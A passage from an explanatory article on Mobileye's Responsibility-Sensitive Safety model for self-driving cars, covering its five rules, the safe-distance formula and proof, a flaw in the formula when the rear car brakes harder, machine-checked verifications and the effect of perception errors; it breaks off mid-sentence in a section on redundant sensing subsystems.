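# Limits of the claim that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety vehicles never cause crashes

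## What RSS is and what its authors promise

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules for automated vehicles. The rules specify how much room a vehicle must leave around other road users, and how it must brake or steer when it has less room than that. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published RSS in 2017. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) define the rules and prove that vehicles which follow them avoid certain collisions. Their premise is that self-driving cars might be involved in accidents but "will never cause an accident". Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder and chief executive, has made the same promise in speeches and articles.

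An automated vehicle drives by repeating a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. In the sensing step, cameras, radar and laser scanners feed software that identifies nearby objects and works out their positions and speeds. In the planning step, software picks the next movement, such as slowing down or merging. In the acting step, the steering, brakes and motor carry it out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say little about the acting step because they think control theory already covers it well.

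RSS belongs to the planning step. According to Intel's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, it runs as a layer separate from the planning software and rejects any proposed action that could lead to a dangerous situation. Suppose the planner proposes moving into the left lane while a faster car is approaching from behind in that lane. The RSS layer computes whether the move would leave that car enough room to slow down. If not, the vehicle stays in its lane.

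Mobileye justifies separate rules for planning on its safety-methodology page by arguing that sensing errors and planning errors differ in kind. Engineers can count how often the sensors miss a car in the road ahead, because its presence is a fact, but whether to yield at a junction is a judgement on which careful people may disagree. Proving that planning is safe would also avoid an impractical amount of test driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human record at roughly one death per million hours of driving and assume that the public will want machines to be a thousand times better. Showing this by test driving would take about a billion hours, or some thirty billion miles, and developers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, Shashua's 2018 keynote abstract, describes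 the aim as excluding planning errors from the data-driven approach.

### The five rules

Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) presents the rules with everyday examples. In plain words they are:

1. Do not hit the car in front. Keep enough distance to stop if it brakes suddenly.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. Keep enough room at the sides, and leave other drivers space to respond when changing lanes.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. If another car runs a stop sign, the vehicle must still respond, whatever its rights on paper.
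4. Be cautious where visibility is limited. Someone may step out from behind a parked car.
5. If the vehicle can avoid a crash without causing another one, it must.

The December 2017 version of the founding paper listed only the first four, along with a modest duty of "minimal evasive effort". The October 2018 version made the fifth a formal requirement. When another road user is about to cause a crash, the vehicle must make an evasive manoeuvre, meaning an extra action beyond its basic response, if a "legal" one exists. Here "legal" means that the manoeuvre respects the vehicle's RSS obligations to everyone else on the road, not that it complies with traffic law. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, explains that the vehicle may cross a solid line to escape a collision. It may not trade one crash for another that looks milder, because a judgement of severity can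 miss something crucial, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car.

### Safe distance, dangerous situation, proper response

The *safe distance* is the smallest gap at which the automated vehicle (the "ego vehicle") can still avoid a collision if everyone stays within certain assumed limits. For two cars in one motorway lane, RSS assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as the limits allow, while the ego vehicle speeds up during the time it needs to react (its response time) and then brakes only at the gentlest rate the rules permit. If the ego vehicle would still stop short of the car ahead, the gap is safe. A similar calculation for the sideways gap assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then straighten out, and a small margin must remain between them.

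The ego vehicle assumes the worst case, so it doesn't have to guess what other drivers intend. But RSS limits how bad that case can be because, as Mobileye points out, a vehicle that prepared for everything physically possible would crawl down any street with parked cars on both sides and block the traffic behind it. The limits therefore represent the worst *reasonable* behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that some of these limits need not match what a car can physically do, and they want regulators to set the values.

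A *dangerous situation* exists between two cars when the lengthwise gap and the sideways gap are both below the safe distance. If only one gap is too short, the cars are still safe. For example, cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are safe as long as the sideways gap is large enough. Similarly, a car following another has no sideways gap, but it is safe if it stays far enough behind. The danger threshold is the moment when the second gap also becomes too short. The December 2017 version defined a closely related moment, the "blame time".

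Each car's *proper response*, the action it must take next, depends on which gap became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise gap, the car behind must brake by at least a set amount once its response time is over, and the car in front must not brake harder than the assumed limit. If it was the sideways gap, whichever car is moving sideways towards the other must stop doing so. Under the model, any car that broke its proper response between the danger threshold and the impact is responsible for the collision, and both cars can be. For example, a driver who drifts into the ego vehicle's lane and keeps drifting is at fault, while the ego vehicle is not at fault if it held its lane and had no evasive manoeuvre available.

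### Three claims in one sentence

People may take the claim that RSS vehicles never cause crashes as any of three very different promises: that such a vehicle is never in a crash, that it never causes one, or that it is never at fault as the model defines it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that the vehicle will never be in a crash. They call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it at any later time, and they show that no action in ordinary traffic meets this definition. Their example is a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. Nothing it does can ensure that none of them will hit it. They add that automated vehicles can't be required to avoid such positions, because these occur on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid them would never leave the parking lot. But nobody would blame the central car if the car on its left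 suddenly swerved into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base RSS on this difference between being in a crash and being to blame for it.

Of the claims made for RSS, the mathematics comes closest to proving that the vehicle is never at fault in the model. Part of this is true by definition, because under RSS a car that always makes the proper response is not at fault. The proof also shows that if every car on a multi-lane road makes the proper response, no collision occurs, so any collision there means that at least one car failed to make it.

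The formal definitions alone don't support the claim that a car "never causes a crash", because they cover distances, accelerations and responsibility, and the word "cause" appears only in the surrounding prose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues link responsibility to cause through a requirement they call *soundness*. When the self-driving car is not responsible under the model, that verdict should clearly match common-sense human judgement. They accept errors in the other direction, since holding the car responsible too readily only makes it more careful.

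Soundness is a claim about how people judge crashes, and no theorem can establish it. Mobileye's white paper *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies RSS to crash types catalogued by the US road-safety regulator, discusses a car that enters a junction without having priority. The car with priority is far enough away to stop, but fails to and hits it. Under RSS, the car with priority can bear all the blame. Mobileye concedes that people would often blame the intruder too, but answers that the rule makes an automated vehicle brake even when it has priority. That is a fair answer when the automated vehicle has priority. But if the automated vehicle is the intruder, under the same rule it can bear none of the blame for a crash that, by Mobileye's own account, many people would consider partly its fault.

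### How the wording has shifted

Shashua presented RSS at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul on 17 October 2017. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) relayed the careful wording that the vehicle "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents* also covered the launch and noted that sensor mistakes or mechanical failure could still lead to accidents.

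Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz went further in an op-ed for The Hill, reprinted by AFHU (the American Friends of the Hebrew University). They wrote that RSS defines a safe state in which the car "cannot cause an accident", whatever the vehicles around it do. They also conceded that self-driving cars cannot avoid accidents that come from actions beyond their control. The two statements are compatible, but readers must already distinguish causing a crash from being in one to see why.

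In the December 2017 version of the paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state without qualification that self-driving cars "will never cause an accident". They also say in that version that RSS formalises the common sense of human judgement and that they are not giving an account of legal blame. In the outline, their "100% guarantee" is that the planning module will make no mistakes for which the vehicle is responsible. In the section on RSS itself, they extend the promise to the cars, which is a broader claim because a car includes more than its planner.

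In May 2018, Shashua restored the missing condition in remarks reported in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). He said that after an accident, the company need only show that there was no sensing mistake. If there was none, he argued, the car's actions "cannot cause an accident" and the other driver is to blame. This argument leaves out failures of the car's own brakes and assumes that there is another driver to blame.

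The October 2018 version, like the earlier one, describes the guarantee of never causing an accident as the "ultimate goal". The main change is that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues now present RSS as a formal interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, roughly the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Ten months earlier, they had disclaimed any account of legal blame. Yet the same revision that tied the model to a legal standard also removed the word "blame" from one of its central terms, changing "blame time" to "danger threshold".

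Mobileye's later statements vary between an aim and a guarantee. In 2019 Mobileye said its goal was for the vehicle to drive carefully enough not to be the cause of an accident. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) prefaces with "we believe" its claim that any vehicle following the five rules will never cause an accident, and invites outsiders to find a scenario that RSS cannot handle. On its safety-methodology page, Mobileye says without that qualifier that safe distances and proper responses guarantee that "accidents will never be caused by the AV agent" (AV means autonomous vehicle).

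That last page also shows how far the "never" extends. Mobileye sets a target of zero failures for its driving policy, its term for the planning step. For perception, it aims only for the longest possible average time between failures. For the whole system, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for a failure rate at least as good as that of human drivers and the elimination of unreasonable risk. A few lines after its "never", the white paper predicts that RSS vehicles would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate, which is still above zero. The remaining accidents would presumably come mostly from sensing errors, to which the founding paper applies its target of one death per billion hours.

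### Who uses RSS

RSS is used on the road mainly in Mobileye's own products. Mobileye (2026) states in its annual report for 2025 that RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. By the end of 2025, it had delivered more than 350,000 SuperVision systems to Zeekr, Polestar and other brands. The report also lists RSS as part of three products that were still awaiting commercial deployment: Surround ADAS, a cheaper assistance system; Chauffeur, which would let the driver look away; and Drive, which needs no driver. The RSS vehicles available in large numbers therefore still had a human in charge, which makes any test of the promise harder to interpret because the human can also prevent or cause a crash.

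Drive was in road trials during 2026. Mobileye (2026) announced in its second-quarter results that MOIA, a Volkswagen company, had begun testing with members of the public in Hamburg, with safety drivers on board. In September, Mobileye (2026) said Drive accounted for more than 60 percent of Germany's valid permits for testing Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision within set conditions. Mobileye also plans to run its own robotaxi service in a US city from 2027, according to Popa (2026).

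Outside Mobileye, the Chinese technology firm Baidu built RSS into its Apollo driving platform and in 2019 incorporated the first open-source implementation. The French supplier Valeo contributes research, and Arizona's Institute for Automated Mobility has used RSS as the basis for its testing. The clearest official adoption is a standard from the China ITS Industry Alliance, numbered 0116-2019, which Mobileye lists as taking RSS as the basis for its principles of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response. Mobileye also lists IEEE 2846 and two ISO documents, but describes them only as work on automated-driving safety in general, so their inclusion is weak evidence that anyone has adopted RSS.

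### What the promise rests on

For the proof to apply to a real road, and for "never causes a crash" to follow from it, all of these must be true:

- The vehicle perceives the road correctly, including the position and speed of every road user that matters.
- Its own brakes and steering deliver the response that the calculation assumes, within the response time.
- Other road users stay within the assumed limits, including those the sensors cannot yet see.
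- When someone else breaks the rules, an action that avoids the crash still exists.
- Whoever breaks the proper response is also the one who causes the crash.

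## How the no-collision proof works

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a single-lane road where no car swerves or reverses. The ego vehicle can hit only the car ahead, so they first work out how large a gap it needs. They then show that if the ego vehicle reacts properly whenever the gap gets too short, it never hits that car. They add oncoming traffic, neighbouring lanes and junctions later, which makes the guarantee depend much more on what other drivers do.

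### The following distance

Let v be the speed of the ego vehicle and u the speed of the car ahead (the leader). The formula also needs four assumed limits:

- ρ, the response time
- a, the hardest the ego vehicle may accelerate during the response time
- b, the gentlest braking it may use afterwards
- B, the hardest the leader may brake

The safe distance d is then:

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)}

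The term vρ is the distance the ego vehicle covers at its present speed before it responds. The term ½aρ² is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time. It is then travelling at v + aρ, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed with its gentlest permitted braking. The last term is the leader's own stopping distance, which is subtracted from the required gap because the leader also moves forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, any gap counts as safe under the formula.

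Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.3 g before it responds and must then brake at 0.5 g or more, while the leader brakes at 0.8 g at most (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s²). During the response time, the ego vehicle covers 12.5 m, plus 0.4 m for the acceleration. It then needs another 71.4 m to stop from 26.5 m/s, while the leader needs 39.8 m to stop from 25 m/s. The safe distance is therefore 12.5 + 0.4 + 71.4 − 39.8, or about 44.5 m, which is 1.8 seconds of driving at 25 m/s.

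If the leader brakes as hard as it is allowed to when the gap is exactly 44.5 m, and the ego vehicle responds as badly as the rules allow, the gap is still 43.1 m after half a second, but the ego vehicle is already 5.4 m/s faster than the leader. After 3.2 seconds the leader has stopped, and the ego vehicle is 18 m behind it, moving at 13.3 m/s. The ego vehicle stops after 5.9 seconds, right at the leader's bumper.

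Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check the gap only at the start and at the final stop. Those two checks are enough because the leader brakes harder than the ego vehicle. Once the ego vehicle is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap can't close and reopen in between. The proof uses this assumption, b < B, in passing, but the lemma doesn't list it as a condition, which causes problems later.

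### From one emergency to a whole journey

The formula covers a single emergency, but on a real journey the gap may become too short many times. The proof covers all of these occasions, whenever they occur, by induction. It shows that each stretch of driving ends in a state from which the same argument can start again.

1. The ego vehicle is parked. It may not set off while the gap is unsafe, so the gap is safe when it first moves, and up to then it has not run into anyone.
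2. It drives as it likes while the gap stays safe. No collision can happen in this stretch, because the gap must fall below the safe distance before it can fall to zero. If that never happens, the proof is finished.
3. The gap becomes too short. This is the danger threshold. For the next ρ seconds the ego vehicle may do anything except accelerate harder than a, and after that it must brake by at least b. The leader may brake by up to B. The safe distance allows for exactly this, so the ego vehicle can come to a full stop without touching the leader.
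4. Either the gap becomes safe again while the ego vehicle is still moving, which leads back to step 2, or the ego vehicle stops. In that case it waits until the gap is safe and sets off as in step 1.

Two cars can return to a safe distance without the gap between them growing. A 40 m gap is too short when both are travelling at 25 m/s, but if both slow to 20 m/s, the safe distance drops to 31.9 m, so 40 m is enough.

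The induction is useful in practice because the vehicle only has to check its current situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry about "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads much later to a crash for which the vehicle is responsible. The induction rules out such crashes with the car ahead, because from any safe state the proper response is enough to avoid a collision.

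The proof holds even if the leader tailgates the lorry in front of it or brakes for no reason, as long as it doesn't brake harder than B or roll backwards. If it does brake harder, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". The proof assumes nothing about the cars behind, but it doesn't rule out being hit by them either. It also assumes a safe starting state, which a driver who cuts in at close range can take away.

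### Oncoming cars and neighbouring lanes

When two cars approach each other in the same lane, neither is the follower, and both must brake. The safe distance is the sum of what each needs, including the response time. With the numbers from the example, and with 0.5 g as the minimum braking for both cars, each needs 84.3 m, so the safe distance is 168.6 m. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let the car that is on its proper side brake more gently than the one that isn't, which lengthens the distance.)

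The ego vehicle can't prevent a collision on its own. If the oncoming car continues at 25 m/s, it covers 147 m in the 5.9 seconds the ego vehicle takes to stop. Together the two cars would need 232 m, but they have only 168.6 m.

The sideways distance works in much the same way. Each car may be drifting towards the other at some speed w. During the response time it may accelerate sideways by up to α, and afterwards it must slow its drift by at least β. It therefore uses up this much room:

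s = wρ + ½αρ² + (w + αρ)² / (2β)

The safe sideways distance is the sum of the two cars' values of s, plus a small margin μ. With illustrative values of 0.2 m/s² for α and 0.8 m/s² for β, and the same half-second response time, s is 0.50 m for a car drifting across at 0.5 m/s and 0.03 m for a neighbour holding its line. The cars therefore need 0.53 m between them, plus the margin.

The margin μ also allows for the slight weaving that all cars do. No car holds a sideways speed of exactly zero, so without this allowance every car would constantly break the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore count a car as not moving sideways if it returns to its earlier position without wandering more than half of μ to either side.

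The proof also needs definitions of "lengthwise" and "sideways" for bends, since these directions are only obvious on a straight road. It maps each position on a curved lane to a position on an imaginary straight lane of constant width, which works as long as the lane is no wider than half the radius of the bend. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane then counts as going straight.

A cut-in shows how the two distances work together. Suppose a car in the next lane is 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, both are travelling at 25 m/s, and the car starts to move across. The lengthwise gap is already well below the safe distance of 44.5 m, so only the sideways gap keeps the pair safe. Once the sideways gap also becomes too small, the car must stop moving across, while the ego vehicle only has to stay on its path. A driver who obeys RSS therefore never completes this cut-in. If the driver ignores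 RSS and completes it, the ego vehicle's basic proper response won't prevent the crash, and it needs an evasive manoeuvre, if one exists.

### Many cars at once

The argument so far concerns two cars, but a vehicle on a motorway may have six or more around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle them one at a time, in what they call a star-shape calculation, with the ego vehicle in the middle and a separate line to each of the others. Each pair produces limits on what the ego vehicle may do, and it obeys the strictest. For example, if it is still within the response time for one car and may accelerate, but must already brake for another, it brakes.

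The proof works only because the rules for different pairs of cars never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding just one rule could change this. If a car also had to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. Resolving the conflict would mean considering all the cars together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof.

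However, a car must not brake harder than B while the gap behind it is unsafe. A car with too little room both in front and behind must brake by at least b and at most B, which is between 0.5 g and 0.8 g with the example's values. If b were greater than B and the same limits applied to every car, no braking rate could meet both limits. The pairwise method therefore relies on the same ordering of b and B as the distance formula.

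The lemma for whole roads assumes perfect compliance. If every car on a multi-lane road makes the basic proper response at all times, and all lanes share the same geometry, no collisions occur. The proof repeats the induction for any two cars. When the pair crosses the danger threshold, both respond, and eventually either the situation is safe again or they are no longer closing in on each other lengthwise or sideways. They don't collide in the meantime, and the argument restarts the next time they leave the dangerous situation. Since this holds for every pair, no cars on the road collide. Evasive manoeuvres don't invalidate the proof, because RSS permits only those that respect a car's basic obligations to everyone else.

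Junctions need new definitions, because two crossing roads have no common "ahead". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count two cars as safely apart if any one of these holds:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the one behind can stop in time if the one ahead brakes hard.
- The two cars can't reach the same spot at the same time.

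The paper says it is "easy to verify" that the induction still works for junctions, but it doesn't write out the verification. The claim may well be right, but the argument for junctions is less detailed than the argument for a motorway.

The results differ a good deal in how much they ask of other people:

| Result | What the ego vehicle must do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| It never runs into the car ahead | Start from a safe gap and make the proper response | The leader must not brake harder than B or reverse |
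| It never collides head-on | Brake once the gap is unsafe | The oncoming car must brake too |
| It never collides side to side | Stop drifting once the gap is unsafe | The neighbouring car must stop drifting too |
| No collisions happen on the road at all | Make the proper response at all times | Every other car must do the same |

Only the first row describes something an automated vehicle can largely achieve by itself in ordinary traffic, and even that requires the leader to stay within an assumed limit. The last row describes a road on which every driver, human or automated, follows RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call that outcome "utopia" and offer it as evidence that their definitions are sensible. It doesn't predict what will happen to a vehicle sharing the road with people who don't follow RSS.

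### A crash between the start and the stop

The unlisted condition in the distance lemma matters. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the following-distance formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, funded the project. They confirmed the formula when they compared stopping distances. But when they modelled the whole braking process, they found cases in which the two cars overlap while braking, even though the formula shows them stopping safely apart.

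This can happen when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the speeds, response time and acceleration are the same as before, but the ego vehicle brakes at 0.8 g and the leader at 0.4 g at most. The ego vehicle now needs 57.5 m to stop, including the distance it travels during its response time, and the leader needs 79.6 m. The difference is negative, so the formula sets the safe distance to 0 m, which allows the ego vehicle to follow at 90 km/h with no gap.

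But the leader starts to brake half a second before the ego vehicle. In that half-second the gap shrinks by 0.86 m, and the ego vehicle ends up 3.4 m/s faster than the leader. Even with its better brakes, the ego vehicle needs another 0.875 seconds to slow to the leader's speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 1.50 m in that time. The ego vehicle therefore needs a gap of about 2.4 m at the start. With any less, the cars touch while both are still moving at about 20 m/s or more. The formula doesn't account for this because it compares only where the cars would stop, and the ego vehicle would stop more than 22 m behind the leader.

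To correct the formula, Koopman and colleagues add a check at the moment when the two speeds are equal, since the gap is smallest then. Let Δ be the amount by which the ego vehicle is faster at the end of the response time:

Δ = (v − u) + (a + B)ρ

If Δ is positive and b is greater than B, the safe distance is the larger of the original d and this:

(v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + Δ² / (2(b − B))

The original formula applies in all other cases. The check assumes that both cars are still moving when their speeds become equal, as they are here.

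The error also occurs when the rear car is closing fast on the leader, a case Koopman and colleagues describe. If the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s and the leader 20 m/s, with the same brakes as before, the original formula gives a minimum following distance of 27.5 m and the corrected one gives 28.9 m. A vehicle that kept only the original distance would hit the leader at a closing speed of roughly 3 m/s.

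These shortfalls are small and would mostly cause light bumps, but a proof that a car never hits the one in front has to rule those out too. The base example is unaffected because its leader has the stronger braking.

The original paper's proof of the lemma is correct under its assumption that b is less than B. The definition of a safe distance works in every case, because it requires that the cars don't collide at any point before they stop. The induction rests on that definition, so it remains valid. But the formula fails when someone uses it outside the assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this easy to do, because they suggest setting b higher for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. A developer who follows that advice and also sets a low B for a leader with weak brakes ends up violating the assumption.

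### What formal verification has added

Proof-checking software is good at exposing unstated conditions like this one, because it accepts only steps that follow from what the user has written down. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues observed in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) that the RSS proofs were all manual and that some were only sketches. They found a few inconsistencies in the definitions, restated the rules for a straight road more precisely, and turned them into five challenge problems. One of these concerns what happens when some cars don't follow the rules, as is normal in traffic. They examined nine verification tools and concluded that none could even express the problems.

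In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) reworked the theory from the standpoint of logic and separated two claims that RSS tends to treat as one. One, the safety claim, is that if the gap is safe now and the ego vehicle makes the proper response, no collision follows. Hasuo proves this for two cars in one lane. The proof sorts the possible speed patterns into four cases, according to which car is faster and when, and checks the smallest gap in each. These cases cover every possibility only if the car in front can brake harder than the ego vehicle does, an assumption Hasuo calls "crucial".

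The responsibility claim is that a vehicle making the proper response also obeys the five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly. Hasuo states this as a theorem too, but adds that it isn't one "in a rigorous sense", because nobody has defined the five rules formally. In a two-sentence "proof" labelled "an informal argument", Hasuo argues that the rules about not hitting the car in front and avoiding avoidable crashes follow from the safety theorem, and that the other three don't apply on a single lane.

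As with the soundness requirement, mathematics alone can't settle whether the vehicle behaved responsibly. The safety proof assumes that other road users behave responsibly, and the ego vehicle must behave responsibly so that they can assume the same of it. Hasuo therefore thinks it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents.

Hasuo also proves that a whole drive is free of collisions if, at every moment, either some RSS rule's safety condition holds or the vehicle is carrying out the matching response, having begun it in a safe state. This requires a set of rules that covers every moment of the drive, but each rule applies to a particular scenario and needs its own proof, and the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo's workaround is to use RSS to monitor a more complex driving system and take control when a safety condition is about to fail. The guarantee then holds only in scenarios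 for which someone has proved a rule, and the complex system operates on a best-effort basis in the rest.

Hasuo argues that proving a rule is worth the effort because a proved rule is "irrevocable" and can serve for decades. That seems right only if the rule is always stated with its assumptions. The distance formula was also proved, yet it gave 0 m in a case where a car needs 2.4 m.

In 2022 Hasuo described the existing proofs as unmechanised and recommended theorem provers that let a human guide the search, such as KeYmaera X. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to verify the lengthwise distances, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. Their same-direction proof relies on the fact that the point where the rear car could stop always lies behind the point where the front car could stop. In the base example, this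 alone requires a gap of 23.9 m, and the other 20.6 m of the safe distance covers the response time. Their explicit preconditions include b < B, which the original lemma's statement left out.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that if the cars start even slightly closer together than these distances, some behaviour within the limits leads to a crash. So a developer who finds 44.5 m too cautious can't shorten it without changing the limits or giving the vehicle more information. In a simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake, and it hit the car in front. A monitor derived from the proof flagged the violation as it happened, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

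The sideways case was left to future work. It is harder because a car can reverse its sideways drift without stopping, but must stop before it changes from driving forwards to backwards.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, used another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and did include the sideways case. They call RSS a milestone but found "substantial shortcomings" in the original pencil proofs. By their account, the argument is that two cars don't collide during an interval because the front car is ahead at the beginning and at the end of it. They sketch movements that satisfy this condition and still cross in between. Checking the ends but not the middle is the same kind of mistake that Koopman and colleagues found in the distance formula. Here, however, the conclusion was true, and Crisafulli and colleagues proved it in a different way.

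Their machine-checked proof for two cars takes about 700 lines. Extending it to any number of cars in a lane added only about 100 lines, so they agree with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that this step is easy. They disagree about the sideways case, which required 64 case distinctions and which they found "very complex".

They also verified a less cautious version of the following distance. The original formula assumes that the ego vehicle is accelerating at the maximum allowed rate when trouble starts, but a vehicle can measure its actual acceleration and use that instead. In the base example, a vehicle holding a steady 25 m/s would need 36.4 m instead of 44.5 m. The shorter distance relies on the vehicle controlling what it does during the response time, so it is consistent with the proof that the original distance is minimal.

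Crisafulli and colleagues list the assumptions behind their proofs. Every car has exact information on the position, speed and acceleration of all the others, never misidentifies a pedestrian as a car, and moves exactly as planned. All cars follow the same strategy, stay in their lanes and share the same braking limits, with permitted emergency braking ranging from b to B. If b were greater than B, no braking would be permitted, so the case that Koopman and colleagues discovered can't arise in this model. The machine-checked proof confirms the theorem for the ordering that the original proof assumed, with b no greater than B, and doesn't support using the formula when b is greater.

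The machine-checked proofs also don't seem to cover all of the lemma about perfect compliance. Crisafulli and colleagues verify the lengthwise and sideways strategies separately. The lemma combines them, choosing a lengthwise or sideways response depending on which gap became unsafe last. That combination apparently still relies on the pen-and-paper proof.

Other researchers have worked on proofs for more scenarios. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic for writing RSS proofs in which each statement has four parts: the condition at the start, the manoeuvre, the result at the end, and a requirement that must hold throughout, such as the absence of collisions. This lets researchers split a complicated manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping at a chosen place, into parts, prove each part separately, and combine the proofs. *Formal Verification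 of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions, where the original RSS paper left the induction to the reader.

The proof still depends on how other road users behave. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that in general the proof needs constraints on all traffic participants as well as on the automated vehicle. No newer machine-checked proof of the RSS distances seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although researchers still use the distances. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adopts them and acknowledges that the rules always apply to every vehicle, but applies the rules only from the ego vehicle's side because the operator of an automated vehicle doesn't control the others.

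## When the vehicle misperceives the road

Every proof so far takes the positions and speeds of the cars as given. A real vehicle has to estimate them from sensor data, and RSS applies its formulas to the estimates. If an estimate is wrong, the vehicle can comply with every rule according to its own record and still hit something. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, who work for Intel and Mobileye, write in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) that RSS can ensure safe operation "if the perception is error-free".

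### Small errors, hard impacts

In the example with both cars travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 44.5 m. Suppose the ego vehicle overestimates the gap by 5% and measures 44.5 m when the true gap is 42.4 m. The leader then brakes as hard as the limits allow, and the ego vehicle makes the weakest response the rules permit. The ego vehicle needs 2.1 m more than it has, so it hits the stationary leader at about 16 km/h. If the error stays at 2.1 m throughout, the ego vehicle's log records 2.1 m of clear road at the moment of impact, which is the distance it still needs to stop.

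This log couldn't support Shashua's proposed defence that there was no sensing mistake. Investigators would have to check the raw sensor data or find an outside record, such as footage from another car.

Other errors do more damage. If the ego vehicle overestimates the leader's speed by 5%, measuring 25 m/s instead of 23.75 m/s, it leaves a gap 3.9 m too short and hits the leader at about 22 km/h. Detecting the danger half a second late is worse. If the ego vehicle keeps accelerating during the response time, as the rules allow, it hits the leader at about 53 km/h. Even if it holds a steady 25 m/s until it brakes, it hits the leader at about 24 km/h.

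RSS sets only a minimum for braking. On a dry road, a vehicle that braked at 0.8 g once it responded would avoid all of these crashes. But its software has to detect that the vehicle needs to brake harder, and with a constant error of 2.1 m it never detects this.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't expect ordinary measurement errors to cause many crashes, because a vehicle that drives comfortably usually keeps much more than the minimum distance. That is plausible, and explicitly allowing for a 5% error in the gap would require only another 2.2 m. They worry more about objects the sensing system misses altogether and about "ghosts", objects it reports when nothing is there.

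Perception errors differ in what they do to the rules:

| Error | Example | Effect on an RSS vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A stopped car in plain view never enters the vehicle's model of the road | It has no gap to check, so it doesn't brake |
| Phantom object | A metal plate on the road registers as a stopped car | It brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |
| Wrong distance or speed | A gap of 42.4 m registers as 44.5 m | It brakes too late, or too early if the error goes the other way |
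| Wrong class | A pedestrian registers as a car | It applies the wrong assumed limits and predicts the wrong path |
| Wrong lane or right of way | A car stopped in the lane registers as parked beside it, or a red light as green | It applies the wrong rule |

A sensor can meet an ordinary accuracy standard and still place a car in the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped car 150 m ahead. If the stopped car is in the lane, the vehicle must immediately brake at 3 m/s², but if it is on the roadside, the vehicle can carry on. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, which is less than 3.5% of the distance, so a sensor that passes a 5% accuracy test can still confuse them. The researchers therefore want engineers to measure sideways position relative to the lane rather than the vehicle.

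Phantom objects do less harm than missed ones in most traffic. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, a phantom can lead to a crash with serious injuries only if it lasts at least a second and the car behind is following at less than 20 m, or about half a second. Under the RSS rules, the following car would be at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still count dangerous phantoms as safety-critical errors, and their target covers both phantoms and misses.

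### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of at most one safety-critical sensing error per billion hours of driving. Such an error is either a *safety-critical miss*, in which the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, or a *safety-critical ghost*, in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous. They estimate that checking the error rate directly would require recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year.

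They propose to build three sensing subsystems instead, each engineered separately and using different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle goes by the majority. Let p be the highest probability that any one subsystem makes a safety-critical miss in an hour, and let the same p apply to ghosts. The theorem also needs an assumption about how often subsystems fail together. For any two of them:

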